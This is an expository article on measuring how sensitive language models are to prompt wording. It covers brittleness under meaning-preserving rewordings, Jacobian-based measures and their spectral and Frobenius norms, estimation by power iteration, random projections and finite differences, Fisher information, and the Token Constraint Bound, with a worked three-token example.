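# Measuring how sensitive language models are to their prompts: Jacobian estimates and variance over reworded prompts

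## What does it mean for a language model to be sensitive to its prompt?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The prompt's wording affects those probabilities, often in ways the writer did not intend. A model may answer a question correctly but fail when the same question contains a misspelling, is laid out differently or is reworded. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity and measure it in two main ways. Some calculate how fast the output changes when the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model shift slightly. Others reword the prompt many times and record how much the answers vary.

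### From prompt to output

Many prompts consist of a question inserted into a fixed frame, called a prompt template. The template may include an instruction, lettered answer options and a closing cue such as "Answer:". Chat products usually also put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message.

Software first cuts all this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training (768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2).

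These vectors pass through a stack of layers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues describe in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). In each layer an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feedforward block then transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the running vector for that position. The vector as it stands after a given layer is the hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a large matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

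$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the next token after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the tokens that are already most probable (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, *Text Generation*, 2024). If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the more probable one has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5.

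Because of sampling, a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so a different answer to a reworded prompt does not by itself show that the rewording caused the change. Partly for this reason, some researchers measure the log-probability of a token (the logarithm of its probability) instead of comparing finished answers. This also detects shifts too small to change the text. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) defines prompt sensitivity by comparing the log-probability of the same next token, usually the correct answer, after two prompts with similar meaning.

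### Sensitivity and brittleness

Users want a language model to be sensitive to some changes in its prompt. For example, suppose the prompt is "A shirt cost 15 dollars. The price rose to 20 dollars. By how much did it rise?" Changing 20 to 21 should change the answer from 5 to 6, but adding an extra space between the original sentences should leave it at 5. A model that reacted to neither change would get the question with 21 wrong.

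Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes for a given change in its input, whether or not the change does harm. Brittleness is a change in correctness or behavior when someone alters the prompt in a way that should not matter to the task. Many papers, however, use "prompt sensitivity" only for reactions to changes that should not matter.

A small change in the model's output probabilities can alter its answer when a larger change does not. Suppose that only "5" and "20" compete as answers to the shirt question, and that "5" leads by 3 logits. A rewording that halves the lead lowers the probability of "5" from 95% to 82% and its log-probability by 0.15, but greedy decoding still returns the right answer. Now suppose that "5" leads by only 0.1, and a rewording puts it 0.1 behind. The log-probability falls by just 0.10, but the answer is now wrong because the lead was so small to begin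 with. A measure of sensitivity that ignores the size of the lead can easily misjudge brittleness. Low brittleness also doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that answers "20" to every version of the question is perfectly stable but always wrong.

### Which changes should not matter?

Any measure of brittleness requires meaning-preserving variants, which are reworded, reformatted or misspelled prompts that ask for the same thing and have the same correct answer. The shirt question shows what such variants look like and how an attempted one can fail to preserve the meaning.

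| Change | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A shirt cost 15 dollars. The price rose to 20 dollars. By how much did it rise? | 5 dollars |
| Typo | A shrit cost 15 dollars. The price rose to 20 dollars. By how much did it rise? | 5 dollars |
| Format | Q: A shirt cost 15 dollars. The price rose to 20 dollars. By how much did it rise? A: | 5 dollars |
| Paraphrase | A shirt that used to cost 15 dollars now costs 20. How much more expensive is it? | 5 dollars |
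| Borderline: "to" left out | A shirt cost 15 dollars. The price rose 20 dollars. By how much did it rise? | 20 dollars, or 5 if the reader supplies the missing word |

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built *Brittlebench*, a test suite that adds typos, spacing changes, paraphrases and other edits to existing benchmarks. They count an edit as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. They keep typos out of equations, and they had three experts and an AI judge check the riskiest kinds of edit. The judge found only five failures in 2,400 cases, including edits that split "greater than" or deleted "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities. The judge and the experts agreed in 94% of the cases they shared, so the true failure rate could be a few percent rather than 0.2%. Even so, borderline cases appear to be uncommon when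 the edits are mechanical and every question has a fixed answer.

Sensitivity is harder to define for the many prompts that have no answer key. The AI judge in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) accepts a rewrite only if it keeps the same intent and constraints and neither adds nor removes a requirement. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a stricter test that also requires the two questions to carry the same assumptions and implications and to be interchangeable in context. Adding a worried tone to a medical question doesn't change the facts of the answer, but it might well change what a good reply puts first. Under a loose definition of equivalent prompts, that reasonable adjustment counts as brittleness.

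People also judge how similar two prompts are in meaning, not just whether they mean the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions that tell a model how to grade text, and asked annotators to rate whether each pair of wordings called for the same evaluation. The average rating was 76 out of 100. The grading models were inconsistent across these wordings, but given that average, some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences between the instructions.

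Another objection is that two prompts can mean the same thing to a reader but be quite different inputs to the model. A tokenizer may split "shrit" into different tokens than "shirt". In one of Liu and Chu's comparisons, on the small open model Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden states further than changes in spacing, case and punctuation did, and replacing words with synonyms moved them least. Romanou and colleagues reply that tokenization is irrelevant to the user, who expects the same answer either way. That seems right for brittleness, which concerns what people can rely on. Tokenization may help explain why a model fails on a misspelled question, but the failure still counts as brittleness.

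### Small changes in embeddings, whole changes in text

Measures based on derivatives keep the prompt's wording fixed and give the rate at which an output, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, changes as the vectors that represent the prompt move slightly in each direction. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates for several outputs. The calculation runs back through the model's layers, so it requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A company can run the calculation on its own models, but outsiders can do so only where the weights are public. Liu and Chu, for example, worked with models of at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

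Measures based on rewording need only black-box access, since the researcher submits variants of a prompt and compares the outputs. This let Romanou and colleagues test GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose weights are not public, alongside open models.

Derivatives and rewording partly make up for each other's limitations. A derivative covers changes in every direction, including ones no one would think to try, but only in the immediate surroundings of one prompt. Rewording tests inputs that people might actually type, but no list of variants is complete. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models choose between helping a living being and saving an object first, includes a rerun on 262 paraphrased prompts. It concludes only that the results held up under these paraphrases, not that arbitrary rewording has no effect.

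The derivative does not necessarily predict the effect of a rewording, because text cannot change in small steps. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) points out that the valid embeddings form a finite set. In the smallest GPT-2 they are 50,257 isolated points in a space of 768 dimensions, and nearly everything between them corresponds to no token. Replacing a word means jumping from one point to another. A typo or an extra space may also change the number of tokens, so that the two prompts no longer line up vector by vector.

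*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the space between token embeddings may be jagged, because the model never encounters those points in training. But when Marro and colleagues fed Llama 3 blends of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas" and asked whether the result was red, the output passed smoothly from "yes" to "no". Asked for its most common colour, the model answered "green" for blends in the middle. The smooth change is encouraging for derivative measures, which would be of little use if outputs jumped at random. However, the test followed a path between two closely related words, and the blends that the model called green don't correspond to any prompt a person could write.

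Research on soft prompts gives more reason for caution. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that researchers train to make a model perform a task, and the vectors need not match any tokens. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on a version of GPT-2, while also pulling the vectors toward the embeddings of some unrelated text. The nearest tokens then spelled out that text almost word for word, yet accuracy on the original task fell by only about 2% or less on average. So a soft prompt can make a model perform a task that the text nearest to it doesn't describe. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a model to translate soft prompts into words, but its descriptions kept on average only 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

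A derivative could therefore mislead in two ways. The output may change fastest in directions that don't correspond to any rewording, in which case the derivative overstates the model's sensitivity to rewording. Or a real rewording may change the prompt so much that the rate of change at the original prompt no longer holds, and the derivative may then overstate or understate the effect.

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) found that the embeddings around certain tokens are arranged irregularly. They infer that prompts containing those tokens will produce less stable responses than equivalent prompts without them. This inference rests on geometry and on a theorem about transformers in general, and only tests with reworded prompts can establish whether it holds for a particular model.

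### Why the measurements matter

Developers and buyers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and the gaps between competitors are often small. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. For an older model, Llama-2-70B-chat, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst wording. With gaps that large, a score from one template can depend as much on the template as on the model.

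Prompt sensitivity matters more in safety tests, because they are meant to support conclusions about how a model behaves outside the test. If a model refuses a dangerous request in one phrasing but complies in another, passing the test shows little about phrasings it didn't include. When another model grades the responses, its grades can also depend on how its own prompt is worded.

People who rely on deployed systems face the same uncertainty with less warning. Users make typing errors, and companies revise their prompt templates for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2% on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam questions. Someone chatting with a model can notice a strange answer and ask again, but when a program sends thousands of requests through one template, usually no one is reading the replies.

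## How does a Jacobian measure sensitivity, and how is it estimated?

Researchers use the Jacobian to predict how much a small change to a prompt's embeddings will change the model's output. The full matrix is usually too large to compute for a language model, so they estimate a few summaries of it.

### From a prompt to a matrix of rates

Take a prompt of $T$ tokens whose embeddings have $d$ numbers each. Laid end to end, the embeddings form a single vector $x$ of $Td$ numbers. After training, the rest of the model is a function $f$ that turns $x$ into an output vector, such as the logits of all possible next tokens. The Jacobian $J$ of this function has one row per output and one column per input, and its entries are the partial derivatives

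$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

An entry of 2 means that output $i$ rises by about 0.002 when input $j$ rises by 0.001 and the other inputs stay the same. The entries depend on $x$, so each prompt has its own Jacobian.

If someone adds a small vector $\delta$ to the embeddings, the Jacobian gives a forecast of the new output:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta.$$

This is the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curved function with the flat surface that touches it at $x$. If the second derivatives of $f$, which measure its curvature, have a norm of at most $L$ along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}L\|\delta\|^2$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the ordinary length of a vector. Halving the nudge therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) states the bound for small changes during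 training, and warns that it doesn't justify extrapolating to large responses. The approximation is accurate for small enough nudges, but $L$ is hard to find for a language model, so it's hard to tell how small they must be.

### Worst case, total and unevenness

A single number is easier to compare than a matrix with millions of entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch any vector:

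$$\|J\|_2 = \max_{\|v\|=1}\|Jv\|.$$

It follows that $\|J\delta\| \le \|J\|_2\,\|\delta\|$. Adding the limit on the Taylor error gives a bound on the true change:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \le \|J\|_2\,\|\delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}L\|\delta\|^2.$$

When the output is a single number, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, the Jacobian is a single row, the gradient $g$. The bound on the forecast is then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $|g\cdot\delta| \le \|g\|\,\|\delta\|$, whose two sides are equal when $\delta$ points along $g$ or directly against it. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to score how strongly each input token influences a prediction. Liu and Chu apply the inequality to the hidden states of reworded prompts but drop the curvature term, which makes their bound approximate.

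A guarantee without the curvature term requires the Jacobian's largest spectral norm over a whole region, not just its norm at $x$. If the region is convex, that maximum equals the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change within the region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the version for a single output, where the constant is the largest gradient norm. Finding the maximum over a region is much harder than computing a derivative at one point.

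The Frobenius norm adds up sensitivity over all directions:

$$\|J\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}.$$

If each input number receives independent random noise with a small variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared change in the output is about $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. A random nudge of fixed length usually changes the output much less than the worst nudge of that length. For example, if a Jacobian with 768 inputs responds to only one direction, its spectral and Frobenius norms are equal, yet a random nudge has on average about 1/28 of the effect of the worst one. A rewording is neither random noise nor the worst possible nudge, so neither norm directly gives its effect.

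The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A value near 1 means nudges in all these directions matter about equally, while a high value means some directions matter far more than others. Multiplying every entry of $J$ by 1,000 leaves the condition number unchanged, so it doesn't measure overall sensitivity.

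Both norms, by contrast, depend on the units in which a model stores its embeddings. If a model stored every embedding at twice the usual length and halved it again before the first layer, it would give the same answers, but its Jacobian would be half as large. Longer prompts also add columns to the Jacobian, and the squared Frobenius norm is a sum over all of them. Comparing raw norms between models, or between prompts of different lengths, can therefore be misleading unless the researcher corrects for scale and length.

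### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a tiny model has a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a final hidden state of two numbers. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden state. Let the output vectors be $w_A=(1,0)$, $w_B=(0,1)$ and $w_C=(-1,-1)$, and let the hidden state be $h=(1,0)$. The logits are then 1, 0 and −1, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

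Differentiating the softmax function gives the row of the probability Jacobian for each token $i$:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial h} = p_i\,(w_i-\bar w), \qquad \bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k.$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average output vector, weighted by probability, which is about $(0.575, 0.155)$. The full matrix is

$$J_p \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.283 & -0.103\\ -0.141 & 0.207\\ -0.142 & -0.104\end{pmatrix}.$$

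Each column adds up to zero, because any probability one token gains must come from the others. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the six squared entries, is about 0.43. The singular values are about 0.38 and 0.20, so the spectral norm is 0.38 and the condition number is 1.9.

If the hidden state changes by $\delta=(-0.1, 0.1)$, the predicted change in token A's probability is $0.283\times(-0.1) + (-0.103)\times 0.1 \approx -0.039$. Recomputing the softmax at the new hidden state, $(0.9, 0.1)$, gives a true change of −0.040. When $\delta$ is ten times as large, the prediction is still usable, at −0.39 against a true change of −0.42. When $\delta$ is thirty times as large, the prediction is −1.16, which is impossible because A started with a probability of only 0.665. The true change is −0.66.

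The example also shows that dropping the curvature term can make the limit on the change too low. The nudge has a length of 0.141, so without that term the spectral norm would limit the combined change in the three probabilities to $0.379\times0.141\approx0.0536$. The actual change has a length of 0.0540. The excess is less than 1% here, but it would grow with a larger nudge or a more sharply curved function.

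### The choice of output and input

The same hidden state can look more or less sensitive depending on which output the researcher differentiates. The worst direction can change too.

| Output in the three-token example | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Direction with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three logits | 1.73 | 2.00 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| The three probabilities | 0.38 | 0.43 | (0.88, −0.48) |
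| Log-probability of token A | 0.45 | 0.45 | (0.94, −0.34) |

A step along $(0.71, 0.71)$ moves the logits more than any other step of the same length, but it raises A and B together, so the probability they gain comes from C, which has little. A step along $(0.71, -0.71)$ moves the logits least, but it shifts the probabilities about two-thirds more than the first step does because it moves probability from B, the main competitor, to A. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities at all.

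Probabilities have the opposite weakness, since they barely move when the model is confident. If the hidden state is $(5,0)$ instead of $(1,0)$, token A has a probability of 99.3%. The logit Jacobian stays the same, but the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian falls from 0.43 to 0.013. At a temperature of 1, the spectral norm of the probability Jacobian is at most half that of the logit Jacobian, because the softmax function has a Lipschitz constant of ½. Luo and colleagues proved this value, where some earlier papers had given 1.

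The size of the log-probability gradient depends on which token the researcher picks. In the confident model, the gradient for A has a length of only about 0.01, while the gradient for B has a length of 1.4. If B is the correct answer, the model is confidently wrong, and B's log-probability is very sensitive even though the probabilities hardly move. For an answer several tokens long, a researcher can fix the answer and add up its tokens' log-probabilities. The derivative of that sum doesn't cover answers that diverge from the fixed one after the first changed token.

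The choice of input matters as well. The example starts from the final hidden state, so it measures only the last step of the model. To start from the embeddings, the chain rule multiplies this Jacobian by the Jacobian of all the earlier layers:

$$J_{\text{embeddings}\to p} = J_{h\to p}\; J_{\text{embeddings}\to h}.$$

The spectral norm of the product of the two Jacobians is at most the product of their spectral norms. It can be far smaller if the earlier layers amplify changes mostly in directions that barely affect the last step's output. A Jacobian taken from a later hidden state leaves out any amplification or damping in the earlier layers, so its norm is not comparable with the norm of one taken from the embeddings.

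### Sensitivity of the whole distribution

Many prompts have no single correct next token. For these, researchers often compare the whole probability distribution before the nudge, $p$, with the distribution after it, $p'$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{p'_i}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since zero is its minimum, its slope at $\delta=0$ is also zero, and a first-order approximation would forecast no change in any direction. The leading term is quadratic:

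$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta, \qquad F = J_z^\top\left(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top\right)J_z.$$

Here $J_z$ is the Jacobian of the logits, and $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly a distribution changes as its inputs change. Second-order approximations normally require the network's second derivatives. This one needs only the Jacobian because, as Liu and colleagues show in *Jacobian Scopes*, the terms containing second derivatives vanish at the original prompt.

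The quantity $\delta^\top F\delta$ is the variance of the changes that the nudge makes to the tokens' logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the three-token example, the nudge $(-0.1, 0.1)$ changes the logits by −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The weighted variance is 0.0073, so the predicted divergence is half that, 0.0037, and the true value is 0.0038. Raising all the logits equally gives zero variance, which is correct because the probabilities stay the same.

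The largest eigenvalue of $F$ gives the worst case, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose it as a measure of robustness in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. The trace of $F$, the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the average effect of a random nudge. In the example, the worst direction for the divergence is almost exactly $(1,0)$, which differs from all three directions in the table. So the most sensitive direction depends on what the researcher counts as a change in the output.

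### Products instead of the full matrix

For the smallest GPT-2 model and a 100-token prompt, the Jacobian from the embeddings to the logits has 50,257 rows and 76,800 columns. It has about 3.9 billion entries, about 31 times the number of weights in the model, and would take up about 15 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Researchers avoid storing the matrix by computing its product with chosen vectors, using the same automatic differentiation software used to train models.

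To compute a vector-Jacobian product, $u^\top J$, the researcher chooses a weight for each output, which together make up $u$, and adds the weighted outputs into one number. A backward pass then computes the derivative of that number by working back through the layers. One pass gives the derivative with respect to every embedding in the prompt. If $u$ has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, the result is one row of the Jacobian. Liu and colleagues timed the backward pass for a short translation prompt at 0.027 seconds on a single workstation graphics card, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass that produces the prediction. The backward pass was this quick partly because they skipped computing derivatives with respect to the model's weights, which training needs but this measure doesn't.

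A Jacobian-vector product, $Jv$, gives the rate at which all the outputs change as the input embeddings move in a chosen direction $v$. Software that supports only backward passes can compute it with two of them. The first computes $J^\top a$ for a placeholder vector $a$. The second differentiates the dot product of $J^\top a$ and $v$ with respect to $a$. Because $J^\top a$ is linear in $a$, this gives $Jv$ whatever the value of $a$. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) describes this procedure for image reconstruction.

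If someone does need the full Jacobian, they can avoid running one backward pass per logit. A language model's logits are a fixed matrix times its final hidden state, so they can compute the Jacobian of that hidden state and multiply it by the matrix. For the smallest GPT-2, this takes 768 backward passes instead of 50,257.

### Power iteration for the spectral norm

Power iteration finds the direction that $J$ stretches most by applying the matrix over and over:

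1. Pick a random vector $v$ of length 1 in the input space.
2. Compute $Jv$. Its length is the current estimate of the spectral norm.
3. Compute $J^\top(Jv)$, rescale it to length 1 and use it as the new $v$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops rising.

Each round multiplies every component of $v$ by the square of its singular value, so the component with the largest singular value gradually outgrows the rest. For the logit Jacobian in the three-token example, starting from $(1,0)$, the successive estimates of the largest singular value are 1.414, 1.673, 1.725 and 1.731, compared with a true value of 1.732.

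Each round requires one Jacobian-vector product and one vector-Jacobian product. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) alternates these products to penalize a network's spectral norm during training, which earlier researchers had dismissed as requiring too much computation. Gradient ascent on $\|Jv\|$ is an alternative, but *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) finds that the two methods are nearly equivalent, with no obvious reason to prefer gradient ascent.

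The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early understates the model's worst-case sensitivity. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together, although the estimate of the norm may be good well before the direction has converged.

### Random projections for the Frobenius norm

The exact Frobenius norm requires every row of the Jacobian, at one backward pass per row. A method usually credited to Hutchinson replaces the rows with random combinations of them. Draw a vector $u$ whose entries are independently +1 or −1, and compute $J^\top u$ in one backward pass. On average, the products of different entries of $u$ cancel and only the squares remain, so

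$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top u\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[u^\top JJ^\top u\right] = \operatorname{tr}(JJ^\top) = \|J\|_F^2.$$

In the three-token example, the squared Frobenius norm of the logit Jacobian is 4. Of the eight possible choices of $u$, two give a squared length of 0, four give 4 and two give 8. The average is exactly 4, but a single draw can be badly wrong.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, draw vectors of length 1 instead and multiply by the number of outputs. They show that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. With vectors whose entries are normally distributed, 100 draws give a typical error of at most 14% in the squared norm, or about 7% in the norm, however large the vocabulary is. This makes the method attractive for language models, which is why Jukić (2025) adopts it in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency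 of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*.

Far fewer random vectors are needed per input when only the average over many inputs matters. Hoffman and colleagues penalized the Jacobian while training a small classifier of handwritten digits, using batches of 100 images and one random vector per image. The classifier's accuracy and Jacobian norm were nearly the same as with the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty, and about twice as long in the slowest case they observed. This result doesn't apply to measuring sensitivity at a single prompt, because there is no batch to average over.

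The random vectors can also go on the input side, since the average of $\|Jv\|^2$ is the same squared norm. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses this to measure only sensitivity to changes perpendicular to the input. For prompts, a researcher could in principle draw $v$ from the differences between real token embeddings, so that the average would better reflect the changes that rewording makes.

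### Finite differences

It is possible to do without derivatives by running the model at slightly different inputs. For a small step $s$,

$$Jv \approx \frac{f(x+sv)-f(x-sv)}{2s}.$$

In the three-token example, take $v=(-1,1)$ and $s=0.1$. The formula gives a rate of change of −0.3849 for token A's probability, and the exact rate is −0.3855. Stepping in only one direction gives a less accurate estimate, −0.398, because the error from curvature no longer cancels.

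A similar approach estimates the Frobenius norm. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) adds normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the input, averages the squared change in the output and divides by $\sigma^2$. The noise has to be small enough that curvature doesn't matter, but large enough that rounding errors don't dominate the result. Rounding errors are a real problem for language models, which often run at reduced numerical precision.

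Zhang and colleagues call this kind of estimate black-box because it uses only the outputs of an image classifier. Their method takes the largest effect over a set of random directions. In two comparisons, its results were hundreds of times smaller than those computed from gradients, as expected, because a random direction in a space of many dimensions almost never points close to the one with the largest effect. The term "black-box" doesn't fit language models well. Anyone can change a pixel slightly, but no text corresponds to $x+sv$, so the researcher must be able to feed altered embeddings into the model.

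The costs below are in addition to the first forward pass.

| Quantity | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full Jacobian of the final hidden state | One vector-Jacobian product per coordinate | 768 backward passes for the smallest GPT-2 |
| Gradient of one log-probability | One vector-Jacobian product | 1 backward pass |
| Spectral norm | Power iteration | 1 Jacobian-vector and 1 vector-Jacobian product per round |
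| Frobenius norm | Random projections | 1 backward pass per random vector |
| Frobenius norm without derivatives | Random noise | 1 forward pass per noise sample |

### Origins in image classification

These measures are older than today's language models. Researchers were already penalizing the Frobenius norm during training in 2011, and *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) used random projections to reduce the computation these penalties require. In a large 2018 study, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues established the Jacobian norm as a way to compare trained networks. They wanted to know why large networks often do better on new images than small ones, despite having more capacity to memorize their training data.

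They measured sensitivity as the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the output probabilities with respect to the pixels, averaged over test images, which requires no labels. In the main experiment, they trained 335,671 simple networks on two sets of small photographs, randomly varying the width, depth, training method and other settings. They then compared mainly the networks that had learned the training set perfectly, including 2,160 trained on CIFAR-10. Since these networks all had the same training accuracy, any difference in test accuracy reflected how well they generalized.

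On every dataset in the study, networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Pairs of networks that differed in only one respect fit the same pattern. For example, training on random labels increased both the norm and the gap, and training on shifted and flipped copies of the images reduced both. A second measure, which counted how often a network switches from one linear formula to another along a path between images, did not generally correlate with the gap.

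The norm also depended heavily on where Novak and colleagues measured it. Along paths through the space of possible images, it dropped sharply near the training examples and was higher between them. If language models behave similarly, a Jacobian computed at a blend of two embeddings may be a poor guide to the model's sensitivity at real prompts.

The norm was much less reliable for individual images. Those with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than correctly classified ones. This is because the softmax function makes the length of the Jacobian's row for the correct class roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. This product is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. A low norm for the Jacobian of the output probabilities is therefore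 weak evidence that any particular answer is correct.

Novak and colleagues had reported that the logit Jacobian predicted test performance less well than the probability Jacobian. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the reverse for convolutional networks, a type designed for images. The correlation with test loss was 0.41 for the logit Jacobian and 0.12 for the probability Jacobian. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the later study used a different kind of network and predicted the loss rather than the accuracy gap. But they give no general reason to prefer either logits or probabilities for language models.

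Forouzesh and colleagues favored a noise-based measure on the logits, which reached a correlation of 0.65 and ran more than ten times faster than the Jacobian. This measure first averages the change over all the outputs, so increases and decreases can cancel, and the result is not the Frobenius norm. In the three-token example, the logits always add up to zero, so this measure would be zero for any nudge.

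Novak and colleagues cautioned against extending their findings to tasks such as weather forecasting, where a small change in the input may change what counts as a good answer. Their result depends on a photograph of a cat still showing a cat after its pixels change slightly. A small change to a prompt can change the right answer, as the shirt question showed.

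## Which Jacobian measures have been built for next-token predictions?

Novak and colleagues averaged Jacobian norms over many images to compare whole networks. Later measures for language models usually describe a single prediction. They differ in what they perturb and which output they track, so their scores are not interchangeable.

| Measure | What changes | Output | Cost after the forward pass |
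|---|---|---|---|
| Token Constraint Bound | The final hidden state | Probabilities of all next tokens | No backward pass |
| First-order local influence | Chosen embedding values, pixels or weights | Log-probability of the predicted answer, relative to changes in all the options | For pixels, about twice that of a gradient norm |
| Jacobian Scopes | Each input token's embedding | One chosen direction in the final hidden state | 1 backward pass |
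| Blockwise Jacobian norms | Each input token's embedding | Logits at that position and every later one | Several backward passes per output position |
| Detached Jacobian | All the embeddings, with parts of the calculation frozen | The final hidden state | 1 backward pass per number in the hidden state |

### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, set out to give each prediction a safety margin. (This is a different group from the one behind *Jacobian Scopes*, whose first author is also called Liu.) They ask how far the final hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change by more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. Their answer divides the tolerance by the Frobenius norm of the model's last step:

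$$\delta_{\text{TCB}} = \frac{\epsilon}{\|J_{h\to p}\|_F} = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\,\|w_i-\bar w\|^2}}.$$

As in the three-token example, $w_i$ is the output vector of token $i$ and $\bar w$ is the probability-weighted average of the output vectors. A token adds a lot to the sum only if it is fairly probable and its vector is far from the average. The formula for the norm is exact, so computing it takes only a few extra multiplications by the model's output matrix.

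In the three-token example, tokens A, B and C contribute 0.090, 0.063 and 0.031 to the sum, so the norm is 0.43, and a tolerance of 0.1 gives a radius of about 0.23. The spectral norm gives a larger radius, 0.26, that still keeps the change within the tolerance to a first-order approximation, because a nudge can go in only one direction at a time. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the smaller radius as the largest that does so.

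It's tempting to read the radius as the distance to a different answer, but that distance has its own exact formula. The logits are linear in the final hidden state, so the shortest step that brings token B level with token A has length

$$\frac{z_A-z_B}{\|w_A-w_B\|}.$$

In the example, the distance to a tie is 0.71, well outside the radius of 0.23. But if the hidden state is $(5,0)$, which gives A a probability of 99.3%, the radius grows to 7.5 while the distance to a tie is only 3.5. A step of 3.5 toward the tie changes the probabilities by about 0.70, seven times the tolerance. The softmax function is almost flat where the model is confident and gets steeper as another token's probability approaches A's, and a derivative at the starting point doesn't capture that change in slope.

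Liu and colleagues used a tolerance of 1 in all their experiments. In the original example, that tolerance gives a radius of 2.3, more than three times the distance to a tie. They argue that only relative values matter, which is reasonable for comparing prompts. But because the radius can exceed the distance to a tie, their reported scores are not safety margins for the model's answer.

### Flat distributions and confident ones

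Liu and colleagues compared the bound with two simpler quantities on Llama-3.1-8B to find out what the bound tracks. The first was the logit margin, which is the top token's logit minus the runner-up's. The second was the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 1 if a single token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. It is about 2 in the three-token example.

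| Prompts | Correlation with effective vocabulary size | Correlation with logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 309 diverse prompts | 0.95 | −0.40 |
| 360 high-confidence prompts | 0.08 | 0.62 |
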